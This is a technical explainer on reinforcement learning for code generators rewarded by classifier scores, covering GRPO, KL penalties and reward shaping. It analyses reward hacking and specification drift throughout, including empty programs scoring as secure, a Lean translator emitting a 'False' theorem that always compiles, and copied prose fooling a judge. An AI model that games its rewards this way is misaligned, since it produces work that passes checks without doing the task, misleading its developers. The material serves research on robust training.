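# Training code generators on a classifier's score, and why supervised cross-entropy is added

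## Background: code generators, classifiers and reinforcement learning

A code generator is a language model that writes a program in response to a prompt, usually a plain-English description of what the program should do. Developers first train the model to imitate existing code. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, each program gets a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded programs more likely. The reward can come from running the program against tests or from a classifier, a second model that reads the code and estimates whether it has some property, such as being secure, correct or similar to human-written code.

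A generator whose only reward is a classifier's output tends to fail in two ways. In specification drift, its programs stop following the instructions in their prompts. In reward hacking, its programs receive high rewards without having the property that the classifier should detect. To counter these failures, developers add other measurements to the reward, penalize the generator for moving far from its starting point, and keep training it on correct programs with a supervised cross-entropy loss. All three methods change the probability that the generator gives to each possible program.

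### The generator as a probability distribution

A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as `return` or an opening bracket. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A generator with parameters θ is therefore a distribution pθ(y | x) over programs y, given a prompt x. The specification is what the prompt asks the code to do, and usually many different programs meet it. Papers on reinforcement learning call the generator the policy.

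Supervised training starts from prompts paired with reference programs that are known to be good. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early system for training code models by reinforcement learning, write the supervised cross-entropy of a reference program with tokens w1, …, wT as

L(θ) = −Σt log pθ(wt | w1, …, wt−1, x)

The loss is large when the generator gives the reference tokens low probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by making the reference program more likely.

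Supervised cross-entropy has known weaknesses. It compares tokens, but as Le and colleagues point out, one extra space can break a program, and similarity to a reference is a poor guide to whether code works. The model also always continues from a correct beginning in training, whereas in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, so mistakes accumulate.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled programs

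Reinforcement learning works on programs that the generator itself has written. The trainer samples programs for a prompt, obtains a reward for each, and changes the parameters so that the better ones become more probable. The rule for the change is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log pθ(y | x) ]

Here J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to move the parameters to increase it. E is the average over prompts and sampled programs. The advantage, A, is how much higher a program's reward was than a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of A.

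*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the same formula, in which training raises the log-probability of tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning takes the tokens from chosen reference answers and always uses a coefficient of 1, while reinforcement learning takes them from the model's own answers and uses a coefficient that depends on the reward. A single training objective can therefore include both types of term, though they can push the model's parameters in different directions.

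Most current work uses the policy gradient through one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Sampling takes a lot of computation, so trainers want to take several steps on each batch of samples, but doing so with the plain policy-gradient formula often changes the policy far too much. PPO therefore clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when sampled. Once that ratio has moved in the favoured direction beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored with a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty for changing the policy. For language models, PPO usually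 needs a second network, about as large as the generator, to estimate the baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the second network. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become advantages of roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 become the same advantages, so a trivial difference in score can affect the generator as much as a large one. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards programs for running fast, describes the effect as learning to produce "better code than its other attempts". If every answer in the group succeeds, or none does, all the advantages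 are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. This happens often on hard problems with pass-or-fail rewards.

Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move the generator far from where it started. A KL penalty discourages this by growing as the generator's output probabilities move away from those of the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained code models with a version of GRPO that omits both the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

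### Why the score enters as a reward

A classifier's score is its output, usually a probability between 0 and 1. Since most classifiers are neural networks, it seems possible to use the score more directly, by computing how it changes as the generator's output changes and passing that gradient back through the classifier into the generator. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train image generators this way, using the gradients of a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real examples from generated ones.

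Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, explain why backpropagating the discriminator's score into the generator fails on text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but tokens come from a fixed list, so a slight change to one generally doesn't produce another token. Sampling each token breaks the chain of derivatives between the score and the generator's parameters. Yu, Zhang and colleagues instead treat the discriminator's probability as a reward. The policy gradient differentiates only log pθ(y | x), which the generator computes, and multiplies the result by the score. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, make the same choice for the same reason with modern chat models, using GRPO.

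Training on a classifier's score gives the generator only one number for the whole program, with no indication of which part earned it. Harer, Ozdemir and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Repair Software Vulnerabilities with Generative Adversarial Networks*, blame this for slow training. Yu and colleagues had earlier reduced the problem by completing each partial sequence several times and averaging the discriminator's scores. This gives every token its own estimate but requires much more sampling.

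Harer and colleagues tried to avoid reinforcement learning by giving the discriminator the generator's full list of token probabilities at each position instead of a sampled token, so that gradients could flow back to the generator. But real code, in this format, has probability 1 on one token and 0 on all others, whereas generated code almost never does. A discriminator can use that difference alone to separate the two, without learning anything about code. Discriminators with a single convolutional layer worked better than deeper ones, apparently because they could not learn this shortcut. Two other workarounds from the literature did not improve results in their experiments.

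### Classifiers that score code

Some models estimate, without running a program, whether it would pass its tests. Le and colleagues trained one to distinguish four outcomes, from a compile error to a full pass. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that failed at least one, to give the passing program the higher score. Such a model can also choose among several finished programs after the generator has been trained. *Condor* (2024) reports that its larger version, used this way, raised the share of problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved on one dataset from 52.6% to 62.6%.

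Vulnerability detectors estimate whether code contains a security weakness. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses one as part of the reward in a system named SecCoderX.

Compilability classifiers predict whether a compiler will accept a program. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attached a small one to the generator's last layer, trained it on the compiler's accept-or-reject results, and used it to pick the best of several candidate programs. Their reinforcement learning reward came from the compiler itself, which takes little enough compute to run directly.

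Discriminators that distinguish real programs from generated ones apply the GAN idea to code. In *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), the discriminator is a language model that receives the generator's program and an example solution and has to identify which is which. The generator receives a positive reward when the discriminator is wrong and a negative one otherwise, while a compiler separately penalises errors that it can detect without running the code. Chi and colleagues apply the same structure to general chat, using answers from a stronger model instead of example solutions. A discriminator's score measures resemblance to the reference outputs, so it measures correctness only to the extent that correct and incorrect programs look different.

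### When tests do not suffice

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, concludes that tests are the better reward where good ones exist and take little compute to run. It advises developers who use a substitute to check that it tracks real success. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) observes that a reward from tests is reliable only if the suite is complete and its expected outputs are right. Most programming requests come with no such suite, and the carefully checked suites come largely from programming contests. Machine-written tests are a weaker replacement. When Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with test results as the reward, it averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training on contest problems and 33.5% after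 training on a synthetic collection.

Running tests also takes time, and executing unknown code carries security risks. Zhu and colleagues report that their classifier chooses among finished programs about as well as methods based on unit tests, with a tenth of the delay. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) replaced test execution with static checking, which inspects code without running it, when training a model named DiffuCoder. Training time fell by 9.4% and accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 53.9 to 67.1, though on the harder LiveCodeBench it rose only from 14.9 to 15.5. Static checking helped partly because tests gave almost every attempt at a hard problem a reward near zero. Static checking is not a learned classifier, so the result is stronger evidence for avoiding execution than for using classifiers.

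Tests do not reveal some properties of a program. It can return every expected output and still let an attacker read the database. Wu and colleagues found conventional security analysers hard to use inside a training loop because they cover a limited set of weaknesses and languages and are slow when each step produces thousands of programs. Many also need code that compiles, whereas prompts often ask for a single function.

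How well a classifier can replace tests depends heavily on the classifier. Using contest problems and the same 8-billion-parameter model throughout, Zhu and colleagues averaged 38.6% with their own predictor as the reward, 37.0% with the results of running the tests, and 33.2% and 29.3% with two earlier reward models.

### A running example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The prompt is a request for a function that returns the median of a list. The generator can write only four programs, and each program's score is a vulnerability detector's estimate of the probability that the code is secure.

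| Program | What it does | Starting probability | Score | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returns the median, in plain code | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes |
| B | Returns the median, after checking the input | 0.20 | 0.80 | Yes |
| C | Returns the mean, in tidy code | 0.25 | 0.90 | No |
| D | Has an empty body and does nothing | 0.05 | 0.99 | No |

The high score for D is realistic because an empty function contains nothing to attack. Wu and colleagues warn that empty code would always count as safe. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that a string of blank spaces compiles without error.

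At the start, A and B together have a probability of 0.70, so the generator meets the specification 70% of the time, and the average score is 0.78. If the score is the only reward, with no KL penalty and no reference programs, a generator that fully maximises the average score writes D every time, because D has the highest score. The average score is then 0.99, but none of the programs it writes returns a median.

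## Turning a classifier's probability into a reward

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on its training examples. For example, a vulnerability detector might learn from programs labelled secure or insecure. Its training loss is lowest when its score for each kind of program equals the share of those programs labelled secure. A score of 0.9 then means that about nine in ten similar training programs were labelled secure. It does not mean that the program is 90% secure, and it may mean very little for code unlike the training data.

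A discriminator compares reference programs with the generator's own, so its score depends on the generator as well as the program. If the generator starts writing a certain program more often, the correct score for that program falls, even though the code is the same.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which the trainer can make from the classifier's score by using the score itself, its logarithm, its log-odds, or a simple yes or no. These rewards usually rank two programs in the same order, but the gap between the two differs, and that affects how much training changes the generator.

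### The log-odds of an ideal discriminator

Suppose a discriminator sees equal numbers of reference programs and generated programs for a prompt x. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a reference program is y, and pθ(y | x) the probability that the generator writes y. Training with cross-entropy chooses the scores D(y) to maximise

Σy [ q(y | x) log D(y) + pθ(y | x) log(1 − D(y)) ]

An ideal discriminator can set each D(y) separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives q/D = pθ/(1 − D), so that

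D(y) = q(y | x) / (q(y | x) + pθ(y | x))

log[ D(y) / (1 − D(y)) ] = log[ q(y | x) / pθ(y | x) ]

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of the score. A program that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5 and has log-odds of zero. One that is four times as common among the references scores 0.8 and has log-odds of about 1.4.

This makes the log-odds a natural reward to take from a discriminator. The average of log(q/pθ) over the generator's own programs is minus the KL divergence of the generator from the references. Maximising this average moves the generator's whole distribution towards the references, provided the discriminator stays ideal throughout. Once the two distributions match, every program has log-odds of zero and the generator can't increase its average reward any further.

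Many recent discriminators compare two answers to the same prompt instead of labelling one answer at a time. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the first answer is the reference is 1/(1 + e^−(r1 − r2)), where r1 and r2 are unbounded scores. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score here is also a log ratio:

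r(x, y) = log[ q(y | x) / pθ(y | x) ] + c(x)

The proof starts with two answers, i and j, and the gap d between their scores. In training, i is the reference and j is the generated answer with probability qi·pj, and the roles are reversed with probability qj·pi. The expected loss from this pair is lowest when e^d = (qi·pj)/(qj·pi), and the formula above satisfies that condition for all pairs at once. The constant c(x) is arbitrary because the loss depends only on differences between scores. It also has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt.

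Ma and colleagues illustrate the result with two kinds of answer, A and B. The reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator gives A 20% and B 80%. The ideal gap between the scores of A and B is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, or about 2.77. If half of the generated examples instead come from a store of earlier outputs in which A and B were equally common, A makes up 35% of the generated examples and B 65%, and the gap falls to about 2.01. The generator is the same in both cases, so the reward depends partly on which generated examples are used to train the discriminator.

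The theorem assumes that every possible answer has nonzero probability in both sets and that the discriminator can represent any function. Real discriminators train on a handful of programs per prompt and have to generalise, so their training method also matters. With a 3-billion-parameter student model, Chi and colleagues got a chat score of 48.9 using a Bradley–Terry discriminator and 47.9 using one trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

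A discriminator can also be good at telling reference answers from generated ones but mediocre at picking the best generated answer. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained two discriminators on eight features of chat answers, one for answers written for adults and one for those written for children. Given a random reference answer and a random generated one, the discriminators scored the reference higher 83% and 91% of the time. But when they picked the best of 16 generated answers, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too alike. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since it learns from differences among the generator's own outputs.

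### The best generator under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the exact size of a reward makes no difference to the optimum, which is always to write the highest-scoring program. With a penalty, size matters. Let p0 be the starting model, r(y) the reward for program y, and β the weight of the penalty. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σy p(y) r(y) − β Σy p(y) log[ p(y) / p0(y) ]

Define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

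p*(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(p, p*). The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. The reward multiplies each program's starting probability by exp(r/β), and a smaller β makes the multiplier more extreme.

### Four rewards from one score

The formula shows what each reward would do if training reached its optimum. The last two columns of the table apply it to the running example, where the starting model meets the specification with probability 0.70 and programs A to D score 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99.

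| Reward | Multiplier for the starting probability | Meets the specification, β = 1 | Meets the specification, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | e^(s/β) | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| log s | s^(1/β) | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Log-odds, log[s/(1 − s)] | (s/(1 − s))^(1/β) | 0.21 | Below 0.001 |
| 1 if s is above 0.85, otherwise 0 | e^(1/β) or 1 | 0.46 | Below 0.001 |

Two programs' raw scores differ by at most 1, so training can change their relative odds by a factor of at most e^(1/β). With β = 1 that limit is 2.7, and in the example the empty program D gains on the correct program A by a factor of only 1.3. The limit rises to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which Chi and colleagues used with an unbounded score, it would be e^1000, which is effectively no limit. With a penalty that weak, how far the generator moves probably depends more on the number of training steps than on the penalty.

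If the reward is log s and β = 1, the multiplier is s itself, so the new probability of a program is p0(y)·s(y)/Z. If s is the true probability that the program is secure, then by Bayes' rule this is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the program being secure. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling programs from the starting model and keeping each one with probability s.

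Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, took a conditioned distribution of this kind as their target for Python functions. Their check was a yes-or-no test of whether the code compiles, which 56% of the starting model's functions passed. They trained a model to approximate the starting model restricted to functions that compile, and compared it with two models trained by plain reinforcement learning:

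- The model that approximated the conditioned distribution compiled more often while its functions became only slightly shorter and simpler.
- With the compile check as the reward, compilation improved quickly, but most of the functions shrank to one line.
- With the reward equal to the check multiplied by the starting model's probability, the generator ended up writing one function over and over. That reward is highest for the single most probable function that compiles, so maximising it leaves no reason to write any other.

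Conditioning on "secure" reduces the share of programs that meet the specification if they score lower on average than programs overall. In the running example, the programs that return a median have an average score of 0.73, against 0.78 for all programs. Conditioning multiplies their share by the ratio of these two averages, which lowers it from 0.70 to 0.65.

The log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to odds of 9, 99 and 999, so with β = 1 each extra nine makes a program about ten times more likely. Under log s, going from 0.9 to 0.999 makes it only 11% more likely. Log-odds therefore give most weight to near-certain scores. The probability of D, which scores 0.99, rises by a factor of 42 relative to A's, and D ends up with more than half of the total probability.

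The same multiplier is correct for an ideal discriminator trained to tell reference programs from the starting model's programs. Its odds are q/p0, and multiplying p0 by them gives q, so the optimum at β = 1 is the reference distribution. This result depends on the discriminator having learned that comparison. A vulnerability detector's odds compare secure programs with insecure ones, and don't measure how often a good programmer would write D in answer to this prompt.

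A yes-or-no threshold removes any reason to push a score from 0.9 to 0.99. It also discards information, and the outcome depends on the threshold chosen. At 0.85, only the two wrong programs pass, while at 0.5 all four pass and get the same reward, so training leaves the generator unchanged.

None of these transformations reorders the programs, though a threshold creates ties, so D always has the highest reward or shares it. The transformations can slow the generator's move towards D, but they can't give a correct program a higher reward than one the classifier scores above it.

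### What GRPO's normalisation does to the reward

The optimum above is for a training algorithm that uses the reward as given. GRPO changes the reward by dividing by each group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 give the same advantages as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes the extreme case, in which seven of the eight rewards in a group are equal and the other is slightly higher. The output with the higher reward gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it had succeeded and the others had failed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between their rewards.

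Multiplying the score by ten therefore has no effect on the advantages, but a nonlinear transformation does change them. If a group contains each of the programs A to D once, D's advantage is 1.31 with the raw score, 1.26 with log s and 1.63 with the log-odds. C's advantage falls from 0.48 with the raw score to −0.04 with the log-odds, because D's reward is then so high that C's is about average. The differences between the transformations are much smaller than in the table, since normalisation prevents even an unbounded reward from producing an enormous advantage.

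Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. GRPO usually divides the reward by its standard deviation, σ, but leaves the penalty alone, which is equivalent to keeping the original reward and multiplying β by σ. In the running example, the standard deviation of the score under the starting model is about 0.095, so with large groups a penalty weight of 1 acts like one of about 0.1. A developer who expected the generator to meet the specification 66% of the time would get closer to 27%. The penalty is weakened most on prompts where the classifier gives all the outputs similar scores.

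Small differences between scores are also the most likely to be noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat a learned reward as the true quality of an output plus random error. The variance within a group is then the variance of the true quality plus that of the error. If the outputs are about equally good, most of the variance comes from error, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that error to the size of a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly gives a lower bound on gradient noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a bound a hundred times higher, other things being equal.

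Li and colleagues tested the idea by removing the division while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a learned reward for chat. The model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative writing prompts from another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics problems, where an exact check gave a reward of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. A classifier's score is much more like the chat reward than the exact check, which is a reason to leave out the division when a classifier supplies the reward.

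The division can also help training, however. *GDPO* (2026) reports experiments in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the format of the output. Removing the division reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to zero and average accuracy from 30.2% to 29.3%. Without the division, the scale of each reward affects training again, so the trainer has to set it carefully.

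One intermediate option, analysed in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, so that a group with tiny differences keeps small advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how GRPO and two popular variants handle this step. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") omits the division, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

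### Rewards for each token, and the length of the output

So far each program has had one score. Some systems score every token and add up the rewards, which gives the generator more detailed feedback. Adding up the rewards also makes their sign important, because a longer program collects more of them.

Researchers first studied this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a simulated robot or other agent learns from an expert's example by trying to fool a discriminator at every step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compared three common rewards:

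- **−log(1 − D)** is always positive. Every further step pays, so the agent can profit by going in circles near the expert's path instead of finishing the task.
- **log D** is always negative. Every step costs something, so the agent does best to end the episode early, even if the task is to keep going.
- **The log-odds** can have either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent again learns to stop early.

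The sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always gave 0.5, and used −log(1 − D) as the reward in a task where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop without falling. Every step then earned the same positive reward. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because the task is mostly to stay upright for longer. A good result in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator works.

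*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the opposite on tasks where the agent should finish quickly. With positive rewards, the agent failed in every environment and always ran until the time limit. With negative rewards, it did well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, they were short but the agent succeeded less often. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls the two effects survival bias and penalty bias.

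The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose a token-level discriminator is completely unsure and gives every token 0.5. With log D as the reward, each token adds −0.69, so a 20-token program gets −14 and a 200-token program gets −139. This favors very short programs, even an empty function. With −log(1 − D), each token adds +0.69, so padding the program with comments or redundant checks raises the total.

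Language models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used a fine-tuned model's log-probability for each token as a reward for further training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. They corrected this by subtracting the log-probability from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, so that a token earns a positive reward if fine-tuning made it more likely.

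Subtracting a baseline does not always remove the bias. *LaSeR* (2025) summed such log ratios for each of 32 attempts at a competition mathematics problem, comparing the model that wrote the attempts with its base model. Longer attempts generally had higher totals. This is expected because a model on average gives its own outputs higher probability than another model does, so the typical token adds a little to the total. Kostrikov and colleagues instead addressed the problem by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that stopping has its own value.

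A single score for the whole program avoids the sum, but length can still matter. The original GRPO divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), this means a short successful output is reinforced more per token than a long one, while a long failed output is penalized less per token than a short one. The generator therefore learns to write shorter successful outputs and longer failed ones. Averaging over all the tokens in the group, instead of within each output first, avoids this particular weighting.

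### Bounding and reshaping learned rewards

If very high scores are unreliable, a reward that flattens out near the top should be safer than one that keeps rising. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested this on chat models whose reward came from a model of human preferences. That model gives each answer an unbounded score r. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), also scores a reference answer to the same prompt and uses

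reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − rref))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of r − rref is the estimated probability that the new answer is better than the reference, and r − rref is its log-odds. PAR therefore corresponds to using s as the reward, and the unshaped score corresponds to using the log-odds. A third method in the comparison takes the logarithm of a similar expression, so it corresponds to using log s, although its reference point is stricter.

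Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the data. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before PPO. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Score minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
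| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

The three related rewards ranked as the KL-regularised optimum would suggest, with the log-odds worst by far. The clipped score did as badly as the unshaped one, so limiting the reward's range is not enough. Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off. Because PAR subtracts the reference answer's score, most rewards at the start of training lie on the steepest part of the curve. Versions without the subtraction did worse, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. In a second pass through the data, the win rate declined with the rescaled score but held up with PAR.

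Levelling off is useful partly because high probabilities can be unreliable. In a separate measurement, estimated preference probabilities tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and became much less informative above that. A reward model that behaves like this can separate poor answers from decent ones, but the difference between 0.9 and 0.99 means little. Both wrong programs in the running example fall in that range.

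These results are for chat, and the numbers may differ for code. They also depend on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made the estimates of PPO's baseline network unstable. GRPO has no such network and already normalises the rewards, so there is less for reshaping to fix. With GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate under the unshaped reward fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while with PAR it ended near 62%. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Even with PPO, PAR did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit was keeping the model near its best for longer, so the exact point at which training stops matters less.

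*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes clipping each token's reward to a fixed range so that one extreme discriminator output cannot dominate an update. The method also updates the discriminator several times for each generator update.

Another approach is to reward answers for resembling good examples rather than for getting higher ratings. Wiliński and colleagues compared the two using the same ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. One model's reward was the average of the two ratings. The other's was log D, from a discriminator that learned which combinations of ratings, length and topics were typical of the reference answers. Both started from a model fine-tuned on those answers, which won 79.0% of its decided comparisons with the original model. Training on the average rating lowered this to 73.8%, and training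 on log D raised it to 85.8%. The discriminator's formula included squares and products of the features, so its score could peak at a typical value of a feature and fall beyond it, whereas the average rating always increases with each rating.

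## Why the score alone lets code drift from the prompt

Specification drift, in which a generator's programs stop following their prompts, can happen even if the classifier makes no mistakes. In the running example, the detector correctly rates an empty function as safer than one that computes a median. But the prompt was for a median function, and the score does not measure whether the program computes a median.

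Few published experiments train a code generator on a learned classifier's score alone and then measure how well it follows its prompts. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that use a compiler for the reward instead. Like the classifier, a compiler checks only one property of the code, but it is almost never wrong about whether a program compiles. If a generator trained this way drifts from its prompts, classifier error is not the cause.

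### Classifiers that see only the code

A classifier that receives only the code gives a program the same score whatever the prompt was. Without a KL penalty, the best response to every prompt is the same highest-scoring program. With a penalty, and the raw score s as the reward, each program's starting probability is weighted by exp(s(y)/β), which doesn't depend on the prompt either. Only the starting model p0 links the program to the prompt, and the smaller β is, the more the weight exp(s(y)/β) outweighs p0.

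Whether training worsens the answers to a particular prompt is partly luck. Suppose a second prompt asks for the mean of a list, and the starting model answers with program C, the correct one, 80% of the time, with A 10%, and with B and D 5% each. At β = 0.1, training makes the empty program D about 18 times more likely relative to A under both prompts. The share of programs that meet the specification falls from 0.70 to 0.27 for the median prompt but rises from 0.80 to 0.84 for the mean prompt, because the correct program for the mean happens to score well. An average over many prompts can therefore hide severe drift on some of them.

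*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Its generator translates mathematical problems from English into Lean, a formal language whose compiler can check proofs. The generator writes only the theorem statement, with a placeholder for the proof. The full reward is 1 if the Lean compiler accepts the statement and a language model judges that it matches the original problem, and 0 otherwise. When Huang and colleagues rewarded compilation alone, the generator soon gave the same irrelevant answer to every problem, a theorem that asserts "False". On a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, 100% of its statements compiled and 0% matched the problem. The training used GRPO without a KL penalty, so nothing kept the generator near its starting point.

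A score that carries no information about the specification does not always cause drift. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines a reward from tests with a security reward from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. In a pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so all of them got a security reward of 1.0, including the many that failed all their tests. Since identical rewards give GRPO no training signal, training on that security reward alone would leave the generator unchanged.

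### Classifiers that also see the prompt

A classifier that receives the prompt can in principle score how well the code matches it, but only if its training examples require it to use the prompt. Suppose every median function in the training set is paired with a request for a median, every sorting function is paired with a request to sort, and some of the functions have bugs. If the bugs are visible in the code itself, the classifier can reach the lowest possible loss without using the prompt. It may then give a high score to a flawless sorting function written in response to a request for a median, because no training example pairs correct code with the wrong request.

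The remedy is to train the classifier on good code paired with the wrong prompt and labelled as bad. Failed attempts already supply a few such pairs, since some programs fail by solving a different problem from the one in the prompt. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* adds them deliberately. Its discriminator uses CodeBERT, a model that turns text and code into vectors. Before the discriminator learns to recognise generated programs, CodeBERT trains on groups of three programs, all joined to the same prompt. Two solve the problem and the third solves a different one. The loss moves the vectors for the two solutions together and pushes the third away.

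A reward model that is given the prompt may still make little use of it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, and used a smaller reward model to pick the best. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5%, against 64.4% without selection. When Xu and colleagues removed the question from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1%. Swapping in a different question, or changing the numbers in the original one, altered the scores more than deleting the question did. The scores therefore reflected some contradictions between question and solution, but depended mostly on the solution alone.

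That result probably overstates the danger for mathematics and understates it for code. A worked solution often restates the problem, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. A function may contain much less information about the request that prompted it. All 16 solutions were also attempts at the right problem, so the selection test included none of the off-prompt answers that a drifting generator would produce.

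*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that reward models for chat use the prompt to some extent. Across prompts, the average score for a prompt's responses had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.58 with the average human rating, depending on the reward model. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction reduced the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15. But responses to the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores after the replacement, so a good deal of the score came from the response itself. These figures come from comparisons across prompts, whereas GRPO compares programs written for the same prompt, so they do not directly measure how well a reward model would resist drift.

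Checking only the match with the prompt isn't enough either. Huang and colleagues also removed the compiler and kept the language-model judge that compares each statement with the problem. The generator learned to copy English sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of the answers, the compiler accepted 0.27%, and none passed both checks. In the main experiment, which required both, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 4.04% to 26.15% on the same benchmark.

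### Why writing less code is often the easiest solution

Classifiers often score code on the absence of flaws, such as vulnerabilities or compile errors, and each extra line is another chance to introduce one. If every line independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw, a 5-line function is clean about 90% of the time and a 50-line function about 36% of the time.

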